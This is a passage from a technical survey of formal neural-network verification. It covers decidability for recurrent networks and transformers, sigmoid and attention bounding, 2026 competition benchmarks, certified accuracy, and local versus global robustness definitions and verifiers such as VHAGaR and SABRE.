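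Undecidability means that no method works for every recurrent network, but many individual properties still have short proofs. For example, a verifier can prove that p stays between 0 and 1 however long the sequence is. p starts at 0, and if p and u are both between 0 and 1, then so is (p + u)/2. The verifier can check this step with linear arithmetic, and the claim follows for every length by induction. The hard part is finding a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and implies the desired property.

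### Which transformer queries are decidable

Whether verification is decidable for transformers depends on sequence length, numerical precision and the form of attention. Bollig notes that the general architecture is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. That result assumes unlimited output and exact numbers, and it implies that questions such as whether the transformer ever stops are undecidable.

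Some theoretical work replaces softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. A formula for hard attention contains products and comparisons but no exponentials. If the query is constant, the scores are linear in the input. Bollig uses such a head to find the largest number in a sequence, a task that linear arithmetic can describe completely.

| Network | Sequence | Numbers | Can an algorithm settle every query? |
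|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ReLU hidden units | any length | exact | no |
| Recurrent, ReLU hidden units | any length | fixed precision | yes, finitely many hidden states |
| General transformer | any length | exact | no |
| Transformer, softmax attention | fixed length | exact | yes, if Tarski's question has a positive answer |
| Transformer, hard attention and ReLUs | fixed length | exact | yes, by Tarski's method for products |
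| Any of these | fixed length | fixed precision | yes, finitely many inputs |

The last row is of little practical use, because ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10⁴⁷ different inputs. With fixed precision and unlimited length, a transformer is harder to analyse than a recurrent network, because it refers back to the whole sequence instead of keeping a hidden state of fixed size. Bollig writes that general positive results on deciding properties of transformers "have yet to be explored".

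### Enclosing a sigmoid between two lines

In practice, verifiers use bound propagation and enclose each curve between two straight lines, much as the triangle relaxation encloses a ReLU. Suppose that the input z of a sigmoid unit lies between 0 and 2. The curve bends downwards there, so the line joining its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at z = 1, the enclosure is

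0.500 + 0.190z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z.

The lines are never more than 0.047 apart, whereas a box would allow any value from 0.5 to 0.88, a gap of 0.38. The verifier can choose where the tangent touches the curve, and the best choice depends on the property being verified.

If z can be negative as well as positive, the line joining the endpoints no longer works, because the sigmoid bends upwards on the left of zero and downwards on the right. Between −2 and 2, that line lies above the curve on the left and below it on the right. The verifier instead draws a line from the left endpoint that just touches the curve on the right, and another from the right endpoint that touches it on the left:

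0.472 + 0.204z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.528 + 0.204z.

The network y = σ(x) + σ(−x), with x between 0 and 2, always outputs exactly 1. The first enclosure's upper line bounds σ(x) from above. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), its lower line gives σ(−x) ≤ 0.500 − 0.190x. Adding the two upper bounds proves y ≤ 1.047. Splitting the range at x = 1 and drawing new lines on each half lowers this bound to about 1.012, and eight equal pieces are enough to prove y ≤ 1.001.

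Splitting a sigmoid into more pieces cannot prove y ≤ 1, because each piece is still curved, unlike the pieces of a ReLU. As with products, splitting may never finish unless the property holds with some margin. However, halving a range cuts the gap between the lines that bound the curve to about a quarter.

α,β-CROWN splits nonlinear units with a method called GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions. The same tool can propagate bounds through sigmoids, tanh, trigonometric functions and whole transformers.

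Attention is harder to bound than a single sigmoid because the errors of several steps combine. In the example with two positions, let x₁ = 1 and let x₂ range from 1 to 3. The output then ranges from 1 to 2.76. If a verifier bounds the two weights separately, p₁ lies between 0.12 and 0.5 and p₂ between 0.5 and 0.88. The resulting range for the output is 0.62 to 3.14, which is too wide because it ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Linear bounds keep some of these relationships between variables, but each product and each exponential adds error, and the next layer starts from the wider ranges.

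Current tools have little difficulty with networks that contain a few sigmoid units. The competition's Dist Shift benchmark has 72 queries about networks with ReLU and sigmoid units and up to 855,000 parameters. Six tools settled all 72, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 53 of the 64.

### Vision transformers in the 2026 competition

The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a benchmark of two vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat them as a sequence. The networks classify pictures of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. One has two layers and cuts each picture into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Ladner and colleagues report that the networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and accuracies of about 60% and 62%.

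The team made these networks easier to verify than ordinary transformers by keeping them small and replacing layer normalization with batch normalization. Layer normalization divides by the spread of the current values, which adds another nonlinear step. Batch normalization uses constants fixed during training, so it is linear in the finished network.

Each of the 200 queries allowed every colour value in one picture to change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The time limit was 100 seconds.

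| Tool | Properties reported as proved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's result is surprising because it came tenth overall. On the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, which use ReLUs, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also received ten penalties for incorrect results in the main track, seven of them on Dist Shift.

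The benchmark's proposers removed images for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining queries may not reveal unsound verifiers. When tools disagree, the competition requires a valid counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. No tool found one, so ACT received full points for all 200 proofs. All the properties may be true, but a faulty tool that returned "proved" for every query would have earned the same score. The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are a safer measure of what tools can currently do.

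The proposers had also removed pictures that simple bounds could verify, so these 123 proofs do not mean that the networks are robust on 61.5% of pictures. For comparison, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 queries about the CIFAR-100 networks, which have at least 30 times as many parameters. The two benchmarks differ in training and in the allowed changes, so the comparison indicates only roughly how much harder attention makes verification.

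A transformer is easier to verify when only a few inputs vary. The networks in the competition's cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers. Each network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must determine whether the requested and estimated distances can differ by too much. Only five inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 queries.

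### Binarised traffic-sign networks

Staying within linear arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a network is easier to verify. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed a benchmark of three binarised networks that recognise German traffic signs. Such networks restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy in a car. A unit that outputs 1 for z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise fits linear arithmetic exactly:

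(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = 1) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ h = −1).

The function jumps at zero but is constant on either side, so a solver can in principle answer every query, as it can for ReLU networks. However, the competition's tools proved none of the 45 robustness properties within the limit of 480 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, Vibecheck to 22 and PyRAT to one.

The high number of counterexamples is partly due to the choice of queries. The proposers picked three images at random for each network and tested five perturbation sizes from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. Unlike the proposers of the transformer benchmark, they did not remove images for which an attack could find a counterexample. They also don't mention training the networks for robustness.

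The jump probably explains part of why proofs are hard to find. If the input of a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation is wrong by at most 0.005. A binarised unit with the same input can output either −1 or 1, so any convex enclosure must allow everything between them. Narrowing the input range does not reduce this gap until the range no longer includes zero. The networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and a verifier may have to split many such units before its bounds become useful. Nobody yet knows whether the nine remaining properties are true.

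## Certifying robustness around one input

The 45 traffic-sign queries all concern local robustness, one of the most widely studied properties of neural networks. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it predicts the same class for everything within a chosen distance of that input. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measure distance by the largest change to any input number. A network is then robust at x with radius ε if, for every x′,

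|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ x′ and x have the same predicted class.

Researchers call the set of allowed inputs a ball, whichever distance they use, although here it is a box.

### From an input to a verdict

A certificate for one input takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the input to find the predicted class, and check that this class is correct.
2. Choose a distance and a radius, and write the ball as linear constraints.
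3. Negate the property. For each rival class, describe a point in the ball where the rival scores at least as high as the predicted class.
4. Run one query per rival. If all of them return unsat, the network is robust at that input. A single sat refutes the property. If some queries time out and none returns sat, the result is inconclusive.

The rivals can also share one file, but separate queries can run in parallel and show which confusions are possible.

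Take a classifier whose two scores are simply its two inputs, x₁ and x₂. At (0.8, 0.3) it predicts class 1. There is one rival, so there is one query: find a point in the ball with x₂ ≥ x₁. At radius 0.2, x₁ lies in [0.6, 1.0] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. The intervals don't meet, so the solver returns unsat and the property is proved. At radius 0.25 they touch at 0.55, the solver returns the tie (0.55, 0.55), and the property fails. (If the classifier gives ties to class 1, the property still holds at exactly 0.25 and fails at any larger radius.)

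The limit of 0.25 applies when distance is measured by the largest change to any one coordinate. The nearest tie is about 0.35 away by Euclidean distance and 0.5 away by the sum of the absolute changes.

Comparing intervals is enough here because each score depends on a different input. If the scores were x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ instead, the predictions would be the same everywhere, but at radius 0.2 the scores would range over [0.7, 1.5] and [0.2, 1.0], which overlap. Their difference would still be x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.1. Verifiers therefore try to bound the predicted class's lead over each other class, and the property is proved if every lead has a positive lower bound.

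Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, suggest using binary search to find the largest safe radius. Ten rounds locate a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, if none times out.

Engineers at Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology followed this procedure for a satellite fault detector. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks, each with ten ReLUs, that read histograms of friction in the wheels that turn the satellite. Each network reports either no anomaly or one of three urgency levels, so each input needs three queries. The networks are small enough for the Marabou verifier to settle every query. In one case, it found that noise of about 0.5% of the signal's amplitude could change the output from the lowest urgency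 level to the middle one.

The proofs start from the histogram because Longuet and colleagues could not formally analyse the Python code that turns sensor readings into histograms. Instead, they added noise to each recording ten times and drew a box around the ten resulting histograms. They acknowledge that noise can produce histograms outside the box, so an unsat verdict covers every histogram in the box but not every noisy recording.

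### Certified accuracy in 2026

Each certificate covers one input, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and proved robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside standard accuracy, measured on unmodified images, and the share of images that withstand AutoAttack. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust lies between the certified and AutoAttack figures.

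Ladner and colleagues report current results for the six robustly trained networks in Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
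| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

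The first network classifies 8,354 of the 10,000 images correctly. The verifier proved 6,604 of them robust and ran out of time on 658, which leaves 1,092 with a counterexample. The share of all 10,000 images that are both correctly classified and robust is therefore between 66.04%, if none of the 658 are robust, and 72.62%, if all of them are.

The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy but a higher upper bound on its robust accuracy, so these results don't show which of the two is more robust. The wide network's timeouts alone, 1,433 of them, used more than 16 days of computing. A faster verifier could raise its certified accuracy by up to 14 points without changing its weights.

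The choice of verifier can matter even more. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares three relaxations on the same small network at radius 0.1. The linear relaxation certifies 12% of the inputs. A tighter one with curved constraints certifies 52% and takes about 19 seconds per image, and the tightest certifies 86% but takes five and a half hours. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due to the verifier, and the figure means little unless the report names the verifier and the time limit.

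### What certified training costs

Kaulen trained the six networks with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images. Certified training also reduces an estimate of the largest error the network could make anywhere in the ball around each image. MTL-IBP combines the error at the worst point an attack finds, which tends to be too low an estimate, with the error that interval bounds allow, which tends to be too high. Reducing the interval estimate favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves fewer ReLUs undecided when the verifier runs.

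Certified training lowers accuracy because it rules out functions that would fit the images better but have loose bounds. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) reports that ordinary networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. The networks in the table reach about 84% at radius 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. Certified training explains only part of this gap, since the most accurate networks also have larger and more elaborate designs.

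Networks trained in the ordinary way may have little robustness to certify. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks this way on MNIST digits, to an accuracy of about 99.4%. At radius 0.008, α,β-CROWN could prove only 22% of the robustness properties on average. Papers on certified training usually test MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, more than ten times as large.

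Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some function is accurate, robust at radius ε and certifiable with little computation. This result doesn't show how to train a network with these properties, and the table shows how far current training is from producing one.

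### Why cheap certificates miss robust inputs

Leino traces part of the shortfall to piecewise linearity. The argument concerns certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the predicted class's lead over the other classes by at most Kd. If the lead is more than Kε, the prediction cannot change within radius ε. Once K is known, the check takes almost no computation beyond running the network.

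Consider a network that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ and answers "yes" when the output is positive. The nearest input to (0.8, 0.8) that gets a "no" is (0, 0), at a Euclidean distance of 1.13, so the network is robust at radius 1 around (0.8, 0.8). But the Lipschitz check cannot certify any radius above 0.8, because the output is only 0.8 above the threshold and the Lipschitz constant K is 1.

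Near the corner, the points at distance 1 from the nearest "no" form a circular arc, while the points with output 1 form a right angle. A piecewise-linear network can approximate the arc with many short straight pieces but cannot match it exactly. Leino proves that, for piecewise-linear networks, the same limit applies to every certifier whose border between certified and uncertified inputs is piecewise linear.

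The check misses a much larger share of robust points near corners in higher dimensions. In the square of side ε that faces a two-dimensional corner, about 21% of the points are robust but fail the check. In the corresponding ten-dimensional cube, 99.75% are. Adding hidden units helps. In Leino's toy experiment, two were enough to draw the right boundary, but the network needed 200 before the check could certify nearly every point.

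These results apply to Euclidean distance and to fast certifiers. A complete solver avoids the problem but may take exponentially long. The example also doesn't work when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, because (0.8, 0.8) is then exactly 0.8 from the corner. The theorem therefore does not explain the low figures in the table.

Leino recommends smooth activation functions because a network whose output can curve could compute an input's distance from the boundary, which would make the fast check exact. Smooth activations make the fast check tighter, but they remove the guarantee that a complete linear-arithmetic solver can settle the cases that the check misses.

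### From test images to new ones

Each of the 6,604 proofs for the first CIFAR-10 network covers one ball. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these balls, so none of the proofs will apply to it.

If the test images are a random sample and new images come from the same source, the share of proofs estimates the share of new images that the same verifier would certify. That estimate is 66.04%, and the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.9 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues mention, needs no approximation and gives a margin of 1.4 points. With 100 test images, the usual margin would be nearly ten points.

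Mangal and colleagues extend this to images under attack. If someone alters a correctly classified, certified image without leaving the ball, the proof guarantees that the network's answer stays the same. That answer is still correct as long as the true label hasn't changed either. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius, including one who knows every weight. For the first network, that bound is about 65% after allowing for sampling error.

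The estimate also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed only in their random training seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified shares at radius 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. Someone who trains ten networks and publishes the best result may therefore report a certified share that is high by chance.

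In a second experiment, Le and Cao classified pictures of the surface of Mars by whether they contain frost. They split the test pictures into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. At one radius the correlation was only 31%. Noise probably explains some of this, since each half had 50 pictures and the networks differed by only about six points. For MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, so luck with the test images cannot explain those differences, and some seeds did produce more certifiable networks. Certified training, which Le and Cao did not use, may well reduce the variation. Either way, a retrained network needs new proofs, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

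To guarantee robustness around a particular new input, the system has to run the query when the input arrives. It uses the prediction if the query returns unsat, and otherwise abstains or calls a person. This works even if an attacker has already altered the input. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of what arrived, so a proof for the ε-ball around the arriving input covers the original too. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that some changes are not symmetric, so if an attacker can insert words into a text, the verifier has to check deletions from the text that arrived.

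An attacker can still force the system to abstain. In the two-score example, the network is robust at radius 0.2 around the original input (0.8, 0.3). An attacker limited to that radius can change the input to (0.6, 0.5), where the network is robust only below 0.05. The prediction is still class 1, but the check at radius 0.2 fails, so the system abstains. The system is guaranteed to answer under attack only if the network is robust around the original at twice the attacker's radius. The share of images that the first network would still answer correctly under a 2/255 attack is therefore its certified accuracy at 4/255, which the table doesn't give.

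Running a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on every arriving image is rarely practical. One alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. It certifies the vote rather than the underlying network, and only with high probability, but it works for networks far too large for a solver. It needs about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut this to 51 in an experiment on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by replacing most of the procedure with a test that takes little compute. They tune the test so that, on average, it approves a changed prediction for at most 5% of future inputs. This guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average over many inputs, and the failures could all fall in one rare class.

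### Choosing the radius

By convention, papers usually use radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, which makes their results comparable. The changes were originally meant to be too small for people to notice. However, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people spotted most altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

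A visible change to a picture is harmless if the picture still shows the same thing, but a large enough ball always contains pictures that no longer do. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so at radius 0.5 the ball around every digit contains the same uniform grey square. No network can be robust at that radius for both a 3 and an 8, because it would have to label the grey square as both.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which a leading network failed under attack. In 727 of these cases, the altered picture no longer recognisably showed its original class. Certifying those images would mean proving that the network keeps the original label even when the class is no longer recognisable, so 100% certified accuracy is the wrong target at the perturbation radius used in the attack.

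This also weakens the lower bound on accuracy under attack, which assumes that the true label never changes within the ball. Mangal and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that real images of different classes are far apart. But that evidence covers only the images in the data sets, and the ambiguous images lie between them.

Using a single radius for all inputs is also questionable. Katz and colleagues note that an input deep inside a class should be robust at a large radius, but a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input near a boundary. They propose limiting how much any score can change within the ball, instead of requiring the class to stay the same. This limit also makes sense near a boundary. They tested five arbitrary inputs to an ACAS Xu network, allowing each to change by up to 0.018, and proved that no score changes by more than 0.01 for three of the inputs, or by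 more than 0.03 for all five. One of those proofs took more than ten hours on a single machine.

The satellite engineers chose their perturbations by asking specialists what goes wrong in practice. They tested random noise, a slowly drifting sensor, missing data and a change in the signal's amplitude, each at a range of strengths. For most classes, losing up to half the data made little difference, but changing the amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classification. These results are more useful to an operator than certified accuracy at a conventional radius, because they can be compared with how the sensors behave.

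### A robust answer can be wrong

A network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust at every input and radius. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats, its certified accuracy is 10%.

Certified accuracy can exclude wrong answers because the test images have labels. A new input has no label, so checking it can establish only that the answer is stable. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomised smoothing certified 70% of the images at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correct, so one in five certified answers was wrong.

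### The case for local certificates

Mangal and colleagues make the best case for local certificates. Researchers keep breaking defences that rely on testing by finding stronger attacks, whereas a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the ball. Real attackers can make larger changes, but a network that changes its answer after an invisible change is unlikely to withstand larger ones, so robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement.

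A ball around an input leaves out changes such as fog or a reworded sentence, and critics call it a crude stand-in for "looks the same". Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can write down what "looks the same" really means. Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, since an attacker could fool both. A ball around a few other numbers, such as a picture's rotation angle, can cover some changes that a ball around the pixels cannot.

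Local proofs can also help explain a prediction. De Palma and colleagues allowed only some of an image's pixels to vary and checked whether the answer could change. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, they sorted the pixels into those that provably cannot change the answer even if they all vary together, those for which the verifier found that the answer can change, and those it could not settle. A proof about one image is enough here because the question is only about that image.

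The case for certifying robustness around one input is strongest when the system can abstain and the size of the disturbance is known, as with a sensor whose maximum error the manufacturer guarantees. It is weaker when the radius is chosen only by convention. Even then, a counterexample is useful because it shows a specific small change that makes the network fail.

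## Certifying robustness over all inputs

Since local proofs don't carry over to new inputs, a developer would rather prove a guarantee once, before deployment, and have it hold for inputs nobody has seen. The obvious way to write such a guarantee is to require local robustness everywhere:

for all x and x′ in the domain, |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ r for every i ⇒ x and x′ have the same predicted class.

No useful classifier satisfies this.

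### Why the obvious definition fails

The property fails for any classifier that assigns at least two different classes on a box-shaped domain. If inputs a and b have different classes, the straight line from a to b can be divided into steps no longer than r. The class must change on at least one step, and the two ends of that step are within r of each other but have different classes. The same argument works in any connected domain, because a sequence of steps no longer than r can connect any two points.

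Finding a counterexample does not require a solver. On MNIST at r = 0.1, ten steps lead from any image the network classifies as a 3 to any image it classifies as an 8, and two consecutive images on that path must get different labels, which violates the property. Better training cannot prevent this, because even a perfect classifier has to change its output somewhere along the path.

In the two-score example, where the scores are x₁ and x₂, an input is robust at radius r exactly when its scores differ by more than 2r, because an allowed change can lower one score by r and raise the other by r. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the inputs that fail form a band along the diagonal of the square. Reducing r narrows the band but never removes it. The band covers 64% of the square at r = 0.2 and about 4% at r = 0.01.

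The argument needs a connected domain. Real digits may form separate clusters with gaps wider than r, and a classifier could then change its answer only inside the gaps. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that restricting a proof to meaningful inputs requires a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. Their definition therefore covers every possible image, including noise.

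### Definitions that a network can satisfy

Katz and colleagues proposed leaving the class out of the definition in 2017. Write s_c(x) for the score of class c. They limit how far any score can move between two nearby inputs:

for all x and x′ in the domain, x and x′ within r of each other ⇒ |s_c(x) − s_c(x′)| < ε for every class c.

In the two-score example this holds for any ε above r. It lets a user test an unseen input by running the network only once and computing the lead, which is the top score minus the next highest. An allowed change shifts the lead by less than 2ε, so an input with a lead of at least 2ε keeps its class.

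This threshold can be larger than necessary because scores may rise and fall together. Suppose the scores are x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, which give the same predictions as before. Each score can now move by 2r, so the threshold doubles from about 2r to about 4r, although the lead still moves by at most 2r. Directly limiting the change in the lead avoids this problem. The size of ε also means little by itself, since multiplying every score by ten makes ε ten times as large without changing any prediction.

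Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the class in the definition and exempt inputs with a small lead:

for every x that the network assigns to class c with a lead of at least δ, every allowed perturbation of x also gets class c.

They look for the smallest δ that makes this true, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. In the two-score example it is 2r, apart from exact ties. A user who sees a lead of at least δ knows that the perturbation cannot change the answer. For any lower threshold, at least one input whose lead meets it does change class, though it may not be the user's. The perturbation can be a small change to every pixel, a shift of the image, a change in brightness or a black patch. Another version of the bound covers a single wrong class, for designers who can accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

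Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, measure confidence by the softmax probability of the predicted class, which they write conf. An earlier definition by some of the same researchers sets a threshold τ for one of the two inputs:

x and x′ within r, conf(x) > τ ⇒ x and x′ have the same class.

With two classes, a confidence above τ means a lead above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). A lead of 2r at r = 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.6. With more classes, a confidence above τ still guarantees that lead over every other class, so a verifier can replace the softmax condition with linear ones. The linear conditions also admit some inputs whose confidence is not above τ. In a network with five classes, if the top class leads each of the other four by ln 9, the lead for τ = 0.9, its confidence is only 0.69. A proof under the linear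 conditions therefore holds for every input with confidence above τ, but the verifier may also return counterexamples with lower confidence.

Athavale and colleagues call this definition asymmetric and add a weaker, symmetric one:

x and x′ within r, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ ⇒ x and x′ have the same class.

In the two-score example, the symmetric property requires a lead of only r. No allowed change can turn a lead of more than r into a deficit of more than r, because that would move the difference between the scores by more than 2r.

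Suppose an attacker has altered an input by up to r, and the network classifies the altered version with confidence above τ. The asymmetric property guarantees that the original had the same class, while the symmetric property also allows a different class if the original's confidence was at most τ. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric property is enough when the system rejects low-confidence answers. If it rejects everything below 80%, a small alteration that changes the answer from dog at 95% to cat at 60% does little harm.

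Klas Leino and two colleagues built the rejection into the classifier in 2021. Their globally-robust networks have an extra class, "abstain", and must give any two inputs within r of each other the same class unless they abstain on at least one. A network can meet this requirement by answering only where it is provably robust at radius r/2. If it answers on two such inputs, their midpoint lies within r/2 of both and therefore has the same class as each, so the two answers agree. In the two-score example, the network abstains whenever the lead is r or less, the same threshold as for the symmetric property.

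A network can satisfy any of the threshold-based definitions and still not be useful. When x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the two-score classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.73. At τ = 0.9 it is globally robust for every r because no input reaches the threshold. A network that always abstains also satisfies these definitions. Someone who receives a global certificate should ask what share of realistic inputs clears its threshold.

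### Two copies of the network

In a local query, one of the two inputs is known, so the verifier can run the network on it beforehand and encode only the other run. In a global query, both inputs are free, so Katz and colleagues encode two copies of the network, add the constraints −r ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ r, and search for a pair of inputs that breaks the property. In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues require each copy to refer to a declaration that isn't itself a copy, which makes the dependencies easier for solvers to track.

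Using two copies doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of possible cases. Fewer ReLUs are also fixed in advance, because the inputs range over a much larger region. In the small network that computes the larger of two inputs, a local query around (0.8, 0.3) at radius 0.2 keeps x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9, so every ReLU is decided and one linear problem settles the query. Over the whole unit square, the ReLU that receives x₁ − x₂ can be on or off in each copy, which leaves four cases.

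Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They saw clear advantages in global robustness but recommended working on local robustness until verifiers improved.

In complexity terms, the global problem is no harder than the local one. Two copies of the network side by side form a single ReLU network of twice the size, so finding a counterexample is still in NP. Adrian Wurm's *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classifies a range of such questions, including whether two networks compute the same function. Most are in P or NP when activations are piecewise linear and distance is measured by the largest change or the sum of changes. These results don't make global verification practical, because the running time may still grow exponentially and using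 two copies doubles the exponent.

### Computing the threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes the minimal globally robust bound, δ, by mixed-integer programming. It searches the inputs that a perturbation can push into another class for the one with the largest lead. Throughout the search, it maintains a lower bound on δ, which comes from an actual input that changes class, and an upper bound, which the solver has proved. If time runs out, a user can still rely on the upper bound.

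VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways. First, it looks for dependencies between units that follow from the perturbation or the network's computation. For example, if a perturbation can only raise a unit's input, a unit that is on in the first copy must also be on in the second, so the solver can skip every case in which it is on only in the first. Second, VHAGaR runs an attack that searches for an input and its perturbation together, whereas an ordinary attack starts from a given image. Each successful attack raises the lower bound and gives the solver hints to guide its search.

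The researchers tested VHAGaR on fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a three-hour limit. The average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the general-purpose verifier Marabou. VHAGaR was about 130 times faster than Marabou, and 79 times faster than a version of itself without the two additions. The gaps are in units of the networks' scores, so whether 1.9 is small depends on the network.

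One experiment tested how confident a network must be that an MNIST image shows a 2 before blackening a 3 × 3 square in the middle can no longer change its answer to 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6. Sampling gave a value about three times too low, because it can find failures but cannot rule out worse ones. A user who relied on that value would accept some answers that the black square can change.

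### Following the difference between two runs

A verifier that bounds each copy separately does not use the fact that the two inputs are close. In the max network on the unit square, each copy's output lies between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by as much as 1, however small r is, when they can actually differ by at most r.

Newer verifiers add variables for differences, where Δ denotes the value in one copy minus the value in the other. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so an input difference of Δz gives an output difference Δh between 0 and Δz. On the unit square, the max network computes y = h + x₂, where h = ReLU(z) and z = x₁ − x₂. Since Δz = Δx₁ − Δx₂ lies between −2r and 2r, interval bounds give |Δh| ≤ 2r and |Δy| ≤ 3r. When r is small, this is far tighter than a bound of 1.

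A relaxation like the triangle improves this further. The upper line through the two extreme cases is Δh ≤ (Δz + 2r)/2, which gives

Δy = Δh + Δx₂ ≤ (Δx₁ + Δx₂)/2 + r ≤ 2r.

We now split on the sign of Δz. If Δz is positive, then 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δx₁ − Δx₂, so Δy lies between Δx₂ and Δx₁. If Δz is negative, Δy lies between Δx₁ and Δx₂. Either way |Δy| ≤ r, which is the exact limit. The proof needed two cases instead of four.

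*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier built around this kind of split. SABRE first runs an older tool, RaVeN, which relaxes the differences but never splits. If RaVeN fails, SABRE splits on the sign of the difference that it estimates would tighten the final bound most, then repeats. The property is the one from Katz and colleagues, applied to a single output. The time limits ranged from seven minutes per problem for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign problems.

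| Networks | Units | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
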